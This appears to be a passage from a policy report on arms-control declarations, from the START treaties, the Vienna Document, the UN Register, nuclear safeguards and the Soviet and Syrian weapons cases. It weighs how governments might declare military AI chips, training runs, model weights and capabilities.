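Intelligence agencies share only part of what they know, so a review body that covered military AI would also need armed forces to declare some of their work. Governments have declared other weapons, even to rivals. Under the two START treaties, the United States and Russia told each other where they based their long-range nuclear missiles. European armies have exchanged lists of brigades and tanks under the Vienna Document, and most governments have reported to the UN Register of Conventional Arms at least once.

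These arrangements show how much a government will tell a rival about its forces and what it expects in return, though none of them deals with AI.

### START I

START I limited the missiles and heavy bombers that could carry nuclear weapons between continents. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991, and it was in force from December 1994 to December 2009. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that each side had to hand over its data before signature. The data gave the number, type and location of missiles, launchers and bombers, along with support equipment, related facilities and the missiles' technical characteristics. Each government could therefore compare the other's figures with its own intelligence before it accepted any limits.

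An annex, the U.S. State Department's *Other Requirements*, required the parties to give latitude and longitude to the nearest minute, which locates a site to within about a kilometer north or south. Where similar sites were within a minute of each other, the parties added seconds. An analyst could use these coordinates to find each site on a satellite image.

Each party then sent a complete update within 30 days of the end of every six-month period, according to the U.S. State Department's text of the notification protocol. Between updates, the parties notified each other of changes and events. There were about 150 kinds of notification, ranging from the start of work on a new missile silo to the flight plan of an inspectors' aircraft.

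The public was entitled to much less. The U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) gives different rules for different notifications:

- A party could publish the six-monthly data, and notices about new facilities or the elimination of launchers, after three months.
- It could publish notices about the movement of mobile missiles or major exercises with heavy bombers after three months, unless the government that sent them objected.
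- It could not publish notices of missile flight tests, accidental losses or the identifying numbers of mobile missiles.

START I barred both sides from ever publishing a site's coordinates or an inspector's name from a notification, so a government could tell its rival things it did not want made public. The Hiroshima framework for AI companies has no such private channel.

### New START

The United States and Russia signed New START in Prague in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. A missile counted as deployed while it was in or on an operational launcher. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the treaty's verification rules as less costly and complex than START I's.

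The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* also assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, however many it actually carried, whereas New START had each side declare the number actually on its missiles. A country with 100 missiles of a type counted as carrying eight warheads each, but loaded with only four each, would declare 800 warheads under the first treaty and 400 under the second.

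Bombers were an exception. The U.S. State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that neither side kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers day to day, so an actual count would have been zero. The parties instead agreed to count one warhead per bomber, although a bomber can carry many more. Each side's declared total was therefore accurate under the treaty's rules but lower than the number of warheads it could have used in a war.

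The parties had five days to report that a missile had entered or left its launcher. They also gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left the factory, which helped the other side follow it by satellite. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier. Either government could publish the three totals that the treaty limited and any information about its own forces. The two governments kept the identifiers, coordinates and site diagrams confidential unless both agreed to publish them.

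Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts showed them its front section with the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count the objects without seeing the design. If the hosts said that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with radiation detectors.

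A few checks of this kind can be quite effective. Suppose a country secretly overloaded 10 percent of its missiles, and inspectors chose ten missiles at random in a year. Their chance of choosing at least one overloaded missile would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

The chance of detection over three years would be about 96 percent. If the country overloaded only 2 percent of its missiles, the chance of detection in one year would fall to 18 percent, but the military benefit of cheating would also fall.

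Inspectors could look for undeclared weapons only at the other side's currently or formerly declared sites. They had no right to enter a building merely because they suspected that it held missiles. Inspections were therefore good evidence that declarations were correct, but each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to check that they were complete. To help, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them in ways that impeded verification. Ordinary shelters at missile bases were exempt because banning them would have disrupted normal operations.

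The parties did not declare warhead designs, targets or war plans. The treaty also left out warheads in storage and shorter-range nuclear weapons, both of which the United States wanted to address in later talks.

### How New START's data exchange ended

The parties to New START carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications over ten years, according to buzb.uz's *New START expires*. TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026) reports that inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

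The United States responded by withholding its own six-monthly data from Russia that March and, from June, most of its notifications. In May it published its totals anyway, including 1,419 deployed warheads, and called on Russia to do the same, but Russia did not. Without inspections or Russian data, the State Department could report by January 2025 only that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly at times.

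New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the parties had used its single permitted extension of up to five years in 2021. Russia had proposed that both sides voluntarily keep to its terms for another year. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" (RFE/RL, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes an Axios report that negotiators had discussed observing the limits after expiry. Neither president had agreed to this, and the report did not mention whether the arrangement would include verification.

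On 12 February, Russia's foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said that his country would respect New START's limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* That promise does not oblige Russia to supply data. Each government can still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiations on New START, had warned Congress that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if both abandoned the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

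### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document covers conventional forces in Europe and Central Asia. It belongs to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 participating states, including the United States and Russia. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* calls its commitments politically binding, so a state that breaks them does not violate a treaty.

European governments agreed in Helsinki in 1975 to announce exercises that involved at least 25,000 troops. According to the OSCE, the governments added inspections and annual calendars of exercises in Stockholm in 1986, and an annual exchange about their forces in the first Vienna Document in 1990. Every December, each state sends the others a description of its land and air forces for the coming year. It lists units down to brigades and regiments, with their locations, personnel and major weapons. States also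 exchange information on their defense budgets and plans for new equipment.

Other states can check this information in two ways. On an evaluation visit, they compare a unit's people and equipment with the declaration. On an inspection, they check an area for exercises that the host should have announced. A state has to accept only three inspections a year, and other participants may use them all before a worried neighbor asks for one.

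Governments must announce exercises with at least 9,000 troops and invite observers to those with at least 13,000, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012). In 2017 Belarus and Russia declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, just below the threshold for inviting observers, while Germany's defense minister estimated that more than 100,000 were taking part. Both numbers could be defended, because the thresholds apply to troops under a single operational command. A government can therefore divide a large exercise into smaller ones with separate commands and declare each as unrelated to the others.

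The rules also have a gap for surprise exercises. If troops get no warning of an exercise, their government need not give other states the usual 42 days' notice, and it need not invite observers if the exercise lasts 72 hours or less. This exception lets armies practice for emergencies, but it can also hide the start of a real deployment.

In February 2022 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used the Vienna Document to ask Belarus how many troops, tanks and aircraft would join its Union Resolve exercise with Russia. The encyclopedia article *Vienna Document* records that Boris Gryzlov, the Russian ambassador, said on television that the forces were below the notification limit. NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops in Belarus. Two weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine, partly through Belarus. The request did not produce a reliable count or stop the invasion, but the evasive reply gave governments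 another reason for alarm.

From 2023 Russia no longer took part in the annual exchange, so it no longer covered the army that the other states most wanted to know about. Those states could still exchange data among themselves, but most of them were allies with little reason to fear one another.

### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The General Assembly created the UN Register in 1991, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait with weapons that it had bought from many countries. The idea was that governments might notice a dangerous build-up earlier if they could see one another's imports and exports. The Register has seven categories:

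- battle tanks;
- armored combat vehicles;
- large-caliber artillery;
- combat aircraft, including armed drones;
- attack helicopters;
- warships;
- missiles and missile launchers.

States report to the UN Register how many weapons in each category they sold or bought during the year, and which country they sold them to or bought them from. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) asks for the data by 31 May. A state with nothing to report can submit a "nil" return, which lets readers distinguish it from a state that did not respond. The General Assembly also encourages states to report small arms if they can, under a formula known as "seven plus one".

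The Register's main purpose is to collect reports on arms transfers. Reporting is optional for holdings, meaning the weapons a state already has, and for weapons it buys from its own industry. This favors countries with large arms industries, because a state that builds its own tanks can double its tank force without reporting any of them, while a state that imports all its tanks reveals every new one when it reports its purchases.

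According to UNODA, 175 states have reported to the UN Register at least once, but annual participation peaked at about 125 states in the early 2000s and had dropped to around 70 by the end of that decade. In most years since then, well under half of the UN's members have reported. UNODA says the largest exporters still report relatively consistently, so the Register can include many imports that the buyers never declare.

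UN officials publish the reports without checking them. Readers can compare an exporter's figures with the importer's, but the two often differ. One government may count a tank when it leaves the exporting country and another when it arrives or changes ownership, so a delivery around New Year can appear in two different years. States also disagree about which category a weapon belongs to and whether it is large or powerful enough to count.

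Political disputes can also interrupt reporting. China stopped reporting to the UN Register in 1998 because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, which China regards as part of its own territory. China resumed reporting in 2007. Taiwan is not a UN member, so there was also no importer's report to compare with the American entries.

Exporters' and importers' declarations of AI chips would have the same problems. The Register's history suggests that when the two totals disagree, reviewers should first ask when each country counted the chips. An agreement could avoid much of this confusion by requiring both governments to count each chip at the same point, such as its arrival at a named data center, and to record its serial number.

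### How the arrangements compare

| | START I | New START | Vienna Document | UN Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | The United States and the Soviet Union, then four successor states | The United States and Russia | 57 states | Open to all UN members |
| Legally binding? | Yes | Yes | No, politically binding | No |
| Verification | Inspections and satellites | Inspections and satellites | Limited inspections and visits | None, apart from readers' comparisons |
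| Level of detail | Individual sites and missile types | Individual missiles and their warheads | Units, their locations and major weapons | Yearly transfers by category and country |
| Durability | Expired in 2009 after 15 years | Data exchange broke down in 2023; expired in 2026 | Still exists, but without Russian data since 2023 | Still exists, with much lower participation than at its peak |

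The two START treaties produced the most detailed data but had expiry dates. The Vienna Document and the Register have lasted longer, partly because a government can stop reporting without ending the whole arrangement. This is of little use to reviewers who need data from a particular rival, since that rival may be the one that stops reporting.

### Why governments were willing to declare these weapons

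Negotiators chose objects that people could count. Missiles, tanks and warships are large, slow to build and recognizable for decades. START I and New START also needed pages of rules about what counted. For example, many American missiles are stored in stages, so the parties counted the first stage as the whole missile. The Vienna Document has never defined an exercise as firmly, so its troop thresholds are easier to avoid.

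Governments also expected something in return for their data. When Russia stopped supplying New START data, the United States stopped too. Reciprocity was easier under New START, between two countries with similar arsenals, than in the UN Register, where a country that imports its weapons reveals more about its forces than one that makes its own.

A government gives away little when it declares a silo that its rival has already photographed, and it takes a considerable risk if it lies, because the rival can check independently. But nobody can use satellites to count every rifle or shell in a foreign warehouse. The UN Register has no inspectors either, and its members have kept the declaration of holdings voluntary.

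States could declare how many weapons they had without revealing the secrets they cared about most. The clearest example is New START, where covers on the warheads let inspectors count them without learning how to build one. Similarly, a Vienna Document report shows where a tank brigade is based but not what it would do in a war.

Four arrangements are too few to show that any of these conditions is essential. START I, the first Vienna Document and the Register also date from 1990 and 1991, when the Cold War was ending and governments were unusually willing to cooperate. The conditions were also not enough to keep an exchange going. Russia suspended New START in 2023 even though the treaty still had countable weapons, reciprocal duties, satellites and covers. The conditions are better evidence of what rivals might agree to declare than of how long they would keep declaring it.

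### Would the same conditions hold for AI chips?

Chips are the best candidates for this kind of exchange. Each one is a separate object made in a factory, so states could start counting it when it leaves the plant, as New START does with missiles. They would also need a conversion rule, because chips differ so much in performance. If Velmora's military data center, Eastholm, replaced its 40,000 chips with the same number of a type 2.5 times as fast, it would have the equivalent of 100,000 old ones. Governments could agree on a value for each type of chip and multiply it by the number of chips, much as START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile.

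Large numbers of chips make a full count harder but sampling easier. If 10 percent of the chips at a site were missing from its declaration, an inspector who compared 50 randomly chosen serial numbers with the declared list would have a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one undeclared chip. A missile inspector would need several years to examine 50 missiles. The chip inspector would still have to get into the building and would learn nothing about chips in an undeclared building.

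Offering both sides a fair exchange would be harder. A full exchange would confirm how far China trails the United States in computing power and expose any chips that Chinese buyers had obtained in breach of American export controls. China might want amnesty for those chips before declaring them, which Washington would find hard to give while still prosecuting smugglers. The United States would have to reveal many more sites. Both governments would also have to decide what to do about chips that their companies own in other countries.

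Independent checks would work much better for large data centers than for individual chips, since satellites can see cooling equipment but not processors. New START required nuclear bombers to look different from non-nuclear bombers of the same type, either to satellites or to inspectors on the ground. An AI agreement could improve independent checks with a similar rule, requiring data centers that only run finished models to look different from those that can train new ones. Scher and Thiergart's proposal to divide chips into weakly connected groups would provide such a difference, although only inspectors inside the building could see it.

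A chip count reveals how much computing power a military site has, but not a model's weights or training data. The site's location could also help an enemy plan an attack. The parties to START I handled a similar danger by sharing coordinates with each other but not with the public, although this still gave them to the country most likely to attack the site. Governments accepted this for missile silos, which are easy to find and hard to move. They might accept it for a large data center for the same reasons, but not for a smaller one whose purpose was still secret.

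### Model weights

Model weights meet almost none of the conditions. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with access can make a second copy in hours, and both copies work equally well. A state that declares one model could therefore be running it at one base or at a hundred, whereas a declared count of 400 missiles is a definite measure of a state's forces because each missile can be in only one silo at a time.

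It is also hard to decide when a model has become a new one. Under New START, the parties distinguished new types of missile from old ones by differences that inspectors could see, and held exhibitions to show them. But a fine-tuned model has the same size and structure as the original. A digital fingerprint can identify an exact set of weights, but it changes with even a tiny amount of further training, which may leave the model's behavior almost the same.

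The main obstacle to inspecting a model is that its weights are the secret. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. If a state handed over a model's weights for inspection, the recipient would have the model.

States could instead declare the training run that produced the weights. A run uses countable chips for a certain period, and a notice could give its date and total compute without describing the result. Under START I, the parties sent each other comparable notices of missile flight tests but could not publish them. A notice of a training run would need firm rules about what counts as one run. Otherwise, a state could avoid a threshold of 10²⁶ operations much as a government avoids the Vienna Document's troop thresholds. The state could train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, save the weights, and begin a "new" run of the same size from them.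 Together the runs would use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but neither would reach the threshold. An agreement could prevent this by counting all the compute that went into a model, including the compute used to train any earlier model it started from.

### Capabilities

Governments have declared what their weapons can do as well as how many they have. Under START I, the parties notified each other of the "throw-weight" of new missiles, roughly the weight a missile can carry toward its target. They also exchanged telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. New START kept a smaller version of this exchange, covering an equal number of launches by each side, up to five a year.

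Throw-weight was well suited to declaration because it is a physical quantity with an agreed definition. Rivals could also track test flights by radar and compare the results with the telemetry. An AI model's abilities are much less definite. The same model may fail a cyberattack test when it has one attempt and no tools, but pass when it can run code and try a hundred times. A state could truthfully report a low score from a weak test, and reviewers could not tell whether it had made the test weak on purpose.

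Outsiders can buy access to a commercial model and repeat the test, but they cannot do this for a classified model, whose tests also produce nothing that a foreign radar could detect. New START's equal exchange might still be worth copying, with each side sharing test results for, say, three models a year. But if each government chose which of its own models to include, it would probably choose those whose abilities were already well known.

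Whether disclosing a model's score gives away a secret depends on the ability it measures. A ministry could reveal how well its model translates Korean and do itself little harm. But a high score on breaking into a particular kind of control system would show an adversary what to repair. Governments would therefore be most reluctant to declare the cyber capabilities that other states would most want to know about.

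## What happened to treaties when military work was exempt or hidden?

Governments have often reported on their nuclear, biological or chemical work while leaving military activities out, sometimes with a treaty's permission and sometimes by lying. In the five cases below, no state's report revealed a hidden program by itself. Syria's chemical weapons declaration came closest, because inspectors could check it with samples and interviews. The Soviet Union's reports on its biological laboratories did not help expose its weapons program, which became known mainly through a defector.

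### Uranium for submarines

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of records, measurements and inspections. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for these states' safeguards agreements. It covers nuclear material in "all peaceful nuclear activities". The NPT does not prohibit military submarine reactors, because they are not nuclear explosives, and paragraph 14 of the model agreement lets a state take their fuel out of safeguards.

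The state must first tell the IAEA about the activity. It must make clear that it is not breaking an earlier promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not use the material in nuclear explosives while safeguards do not apply. The state and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA has no say over the military activity itself and receives no classified information about it.

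Paragraph 14 therefore exempts some military nuclear material from safeguards but requires the state to declare the total amount. Suppose a state withdraws 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for a submarine. The IAEA would know the total, but while the submarine was at sea, inspectors could not easily tell whether all the uranium was in the reactor or the state had kept back 25 kilograms, roughly the amount the agency treats as enough for one bomb. They could measure the fuel when it came back, perhaps decades later, and estimate how much the reactor had used.

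Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, calls this a "safeguards gap" in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025). He argues that the agency would lose its unbroken record of where the material had been, and that the first country to use paragraph 14 would set a precedent for others. Britain, Australia and the United States, the partners in the AUKUS submarine pact, reply that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval reactors. Their statement, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), describes paragraph 14 as part of the safeguards framework. That answers the charge that the exemption is illegal, but not Rauf's point about what inspectors could not see.

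No country has yet concluded an arrangement of this kind, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Australia, which is acquiring submarines through AUKUS, and Brazil, which is building its own, are in talks with the IAEA. South Korea formally notified the agency in September 2026 that it wanted to begin talks, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026), and the first technical meeting followed on 8 October. South Korea plans to use uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent. Nuclear weapons typically use uranium enriched to more than 90 percent, so anyone who diverted the Korean fuel would usually have to enrich it further.

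Governments also disagree about who should approve these arrangements. At the IAEA board's meeting in November 2026, China's ambassador Li Song said the board and all member states should decide how the agency monitors South Korea's fuel. The United States answered that the agency already had the authority to negotiate, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The AUKUS partners promise that Australia's arrangement will go to the board "for appropriate action", which leaves open whether the board could reject it.

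No country has completed an arrangement under paragraph 14, so it has neither exposed a hidden program nor falsely reassured anyone about one. But it has already led to some early disclosure. South Korea is discussing its program with inspectors about a decade before it expects to launch a submarine. According to the Korea JoongAng Daily, a foreign ministry official said Washington would not provide nuclear material if the talks went badly. A country that depends on a foreign supplier therefore has a reason to offer more than paragraph 14 requires. Brazil faces less of this pressure because it can enrich uranium itself.

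### Civil reactors under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety relies almost entirely on report and review. More than 50 countries helped develop it after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and it took effect in 1996. About every three years, each party reports on how it meets duties such as keeping an independent regulator and testing emergency plans. Other parties read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers in closed meetings in Vienna.

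The *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Centre for International Law, 1994) applies to any "land-based civil nuclear power plant", which excludes naval reactors and military plutonium plants. Article 27 also preserves each party's right under its own law to protect national security information, even about the civil plants the Convention covers.

Governments take the reviews fairly seriously. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) records that 87 of the 98 parties attended the meeting that April. The parties had sent one another 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79. Thirteen parties submitted no report, but none of them has a nuclear power plant. France received more than 240 questions and sent its own to more than 80 countries, according to *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) by ASNR, the French nuclear regulator.

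The best evidence of results comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress. For *Nuclear Safety* (2010), GAO surveyed 64 parties, and the 32 that responded operated 404 of the world's 437 civil power reactors. Nearly all the respondents considered the Convention useful. Representatives of China and Pakistan said it had influenced their countries to give nuclear regulators more independence. After questions about its own report, the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits with state governments and plant operators.

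These opinions come from the treaty's own parties and do not show that it prevented accidents. Half of the respondents told GAO that the lack of performance measures limited the Convention's usefulness. The parties also cannot force anyone to improve a plant. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and peer reviews compulsory, but China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015).

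The civil limit left a visible gap even before governments finished the text. In April 1993, an accident struck a reprocessing plant at a Russian military complex. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993), published the next month, pointed out that the draft would not cover that plant. Deleting the word "civil" would not have been enough to cover it, because the draft also excluded all reprocessing plants.

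GAO interviewed officials from 24 countries about the draft. Sixteen countries favored a wider scope, most often to include radioactive waste, though some mentioned military facilities. Seven, including the United States, wanted it to cover only power reactors, partly because they considered these the most serious risk. US officials also thought a narrow text would bring agreement sooner. Many of the sixteen were willing to accept power reactors as a first step. When India signed the Convention, it declared that military plants should be covered too, according to the NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit.

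In 1997 governments agreed on a separate convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste, but it covers material in military programs only if a state chooses to declare it or permanently transfers it to civilian management. In April 2026 the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety decided to look for a way to discuss which reactors that convention should cover. France, Japan and Canada had proposed this because of new reactor technologies, not military plants.

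War can also disrupt reporting on a civil plant. Russia has occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant since March 2022 and has tried to report on it under the Convention. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected this and insisted that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant. But Ukraine's regulator cannot properly supervise the plant while Russia controls it.

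Outsiders learned nothing about military reactors from the reviews. The reviews probably gave little false comfort, since the limit is plain in the definition. But other countries never got to ask about a large group of reactors, including those on American and Russian submarines.

### China's civil plutonium reports

In 1997 nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and Japan, agreed on guidelines for managing plutonium. The IAEA published the guidelines the following year as INFCIRC/549. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and once a plant has separated it from the spent fuel, a state can use it in new fuel or in weapons. The nine governments said they would publish their civil holdings every year, and these reports leave out military stocks. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* shows that Japan's report for 1997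 covered both unirradiated civil plutonium, which is mostly separated material, and the plutonium still in spent civil fuel.

China's report for the end of 2016, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017), gave the amount of unirradiated plutonium it held for civil use. The figure was 40.9 kilograms. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks countries' nuclear policies, lists China's military stock as 2.9 tons. If that outside estimate is right, China's report covered

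40.9 / (40.9 + 2,900) ≈ 1.4 percent

of its separated plutonium. The report could have been correct to the last gram and still left out almost everything.

China then stopped reporting and gave no public reason. It was also building two fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. An opinion article, New Paradigms Forum's *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile*, warns that the two "civilian" reactors could yield 1,440 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium. That would equal about half of the estimated military stock. The figure is an estimate of what the reactors could produce and does not show that China intends to put the plutonium into warheads.

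China has moved reprocessing between military and civil use before. In 1987 Vice Premier Li Peng announced a plan to stop military reprocessing at Plant 404 in Gansu Province and build a new civil facility, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body. A report that covers only civil activity is harder to interpret when a government can change the purpose of a plant or its product.

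While China was reporting, its figures contained no information about its weapons. They gave some reassurance about the civil program, which was reasonable while it was tiny. China's decision to stop reporting was more informative than its last few reports, because it drew attention to the civil program just as that program's capacity to produce plutonium was about to grow. But a government may stop a voluntary report for many reasons, including bureaucratic neglect, and other countries had no right to demand an explanation. An AI agreement could at least require a party that stops reporting to explain why.

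### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union, one of the three depositary governments that keep the Convention's official records, expanded its weapons program while the Convention was coming into force. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that also made vaccines and medicines. The whole program employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Its civilian cover was effective because making a vaccine against a disease and making a weapon from it require similar equipment and skills.

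In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed on confidence-building measures, and they began annual exchanges of information in 1987. States were to list their high-containment laboratories, describe the work done there and report unusual disease outbreaks. The Soviet Union declared laboratories, including some run by the Ministry of Defense, and described their work as permitted research. The forms did not yet cover biodefense programs or past weapons work.

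The list gave the correct addresses of its sites but misstated their purpose. Another government could have confirmed that a listed building existed, had sealed laboratories and employed staff who studied plague, without learning whether they were protecting people or making a weapon. A visitor with time, expertise and access to records might have found out, but the exchange gave nobody a right to visit.

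Western intelligence agencies already had suspicions, particularly after the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the Convention in 1984. But they badly underestimated Biopreparat until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its Leningrad institutes, defected to Britain. He described Biopreparat's structure and its work on plague. Britain and the United States then privately pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

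In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts restricted what they could see, but the visitors found equipment that made little sense for peaceful research, including a chamber built for tests with explosives. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, helped host the visit. He moved to the United States in 1992, changed his name to Ken Alibek and gave a much fuller account of Biopreparat's work.

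By then the Convention's parties had added a form on past offensive and defensive programs. Russia completed it in 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged the Soviet program, and declared that offensive work had continued until March 1992, 17 years after the Convention took effect.

The declaration was still incomplete. It said little about Biopreparat and denied that the Soviet Union had stockpiled biological weapons, a denial Alibek disputed. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and foreign inspectors never entered Russia's main military biological laboratories. American officials have complained ever since that Russia has not documented what happened to the program.

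The reports of 1987 to 1991 did not help reveal the program. They did little to reassure the United States, which had already accused Moscow of cheating, though governments without strong intelligence services had less reason to doubt them. The reports became more useful after Pasechnik defected, because other states could compare his account with Moscow's written statements. The new form also gave Yeltsin's government an established way to admit the violation, but his willingness to do so came from the collapse of the Soviet Union and his need for Western help.

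### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The treaty requires declarations and has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals and 41 facilities at 23 sites. Foreign ships had removed the last of the declared chemicals by June 2014.

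The OPCW suspected that the declaration was incomplete and set up a special team that April to examine it. The team interviewed scientists and officers, asked for production records and took samples at declared sites. It then looked for places where these sources disagreed:

- In 2014, under questioning, Syria added four facilities that it had left out.
- Samples from a military research center contained traces of nerve agents or their ingredients that Syria had not declared there.
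- Syria said it had used up or converted about 2,000 bombs designed for chemicals, but could not prove it.
- In 2020 the OPCW concluded that a factory Syria had declared as never used had in fact produced nerve agents or loaded them into weapons.

Each discovery started from something the inspectors could test. If a government declares that a factory was "never used", inspectors can disprove that specific claim with a swab from a pipe. Syria repeatedly changed its story and amended its declaration more than a dozen times, but the OPCW continued to report that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

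The declared stock also helped investigators identify the hidden one. In April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, in part because impurities in the sarin matched a key ingredient from Syria's declared stock. They could make the comparison only because Syria had handed that ingredient over.

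Some politicians nevertheless took the declaration for the whole program. In July 2014 the US secretary of state, John Kerry, said that "we got 100 percent of the chemical weapons out". That was true of the declared chemicals, but the OPCW's team was already questioning whether there were others. The declaration helped to expose the hidden work when people tested its claims, but it gave false comfort to those who treated it as a final result.

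Even good inspectors could not fully examine Syria's chemical weapons program while Assad's government obstructed them. The treaty allows any party to request a "challenge inspection" at a suspected site, declared or not, but no state requested one in Syria. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate. In 2025 the OPCW said it had information about more than 100 other sites that might have been involved in chemical weapons work. It will need to visit them to learn how many were, but the figure suggests that a decade of close review had left a large part of the program unexamined.

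### Where the comparison with AI fails

Biological and chemical weapons were illegal under the treaties that the Soviet Union and Syria had joined, so when Pasechnik described a weapons program, other governments knew it was a violation. If an AI agreement exempted defense and an engineer at Eastholm, Velmora's military data center, described its training run, the engineer would be revealing a state secret but not a violation. Other governments would have nothing to enforce, and the engineer could not cite a treaty violation as a reason for speaking out.

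AI training also differs from chemical and nuclear work in the physical evidence it leaves. Sarin's ingredients can leave traces in a tank for years, and uranium fuel comes back from a submarine in a form that inspectors can measure. A training run leaves weights and computer logs, which the owner can copy, move or delete. Suppose an AI agreement had a clause like paragraph 14, and Velmora later returned Eastholm's 40,000 chips to civil use. Inspectors could count the returned chips but could not tell from the hardware what it had computed in the meantime. The armed forces could also keep the model after returning every chip.

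An AI version of paragraph 14 would also apply to far more activity than the original. Few countries without nuclear weapons want nuclear submarines, which is why the original clause has gone unused for more than 50 years. Armed forces already use AI for intelligence, logistics and targeting, so the leading AI powers would probably invoke an exemption as soon as the agreement took effect. The IAEA is spending years negotiating a separate arrangement with Australia, but an AI review body could not do that for each system and would need standard terms for the whole military sector.

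AI is an easier case in one respect, because reports on commercial AI models also describe much of what the Pentagon runs on its classified networks. A report on civil power plants, by contrast, reveals little about a submarine's reactor, and China's civil plutonium figures revealed nothing about its warheads. A civil-only AI agreement would therefore miss less than INFCIRC/549 does, as long as armed forces keep buying their most capable models from companies.

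## Can a classified AI program be declared in aggregate?

Under paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model agreement, a state reports how much nuclear material its submarine program holds but not how the reactor works. An AI agreement could similarly have a defense ministry declare how many AI chips it has without naming its data centers or describing the work done there.

Most ministries could easily add up their chips, but would find it harder to choose a figure that gives other governments useful warning and little they could exploit. Totals and ranges can do this fairly well for a state with many military sites, but badly for a state with one or two.

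### The trade-off between transparency and security

Governments often reject arms agreements that would save both sides money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to two conflicting requirements. Monitoring must give a state a good enough chance of catching cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the state would rather use the information to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

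In their model, one state might arm secretly while another watches it. If both value future gains as much as present ones, the first state keeps its promise when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

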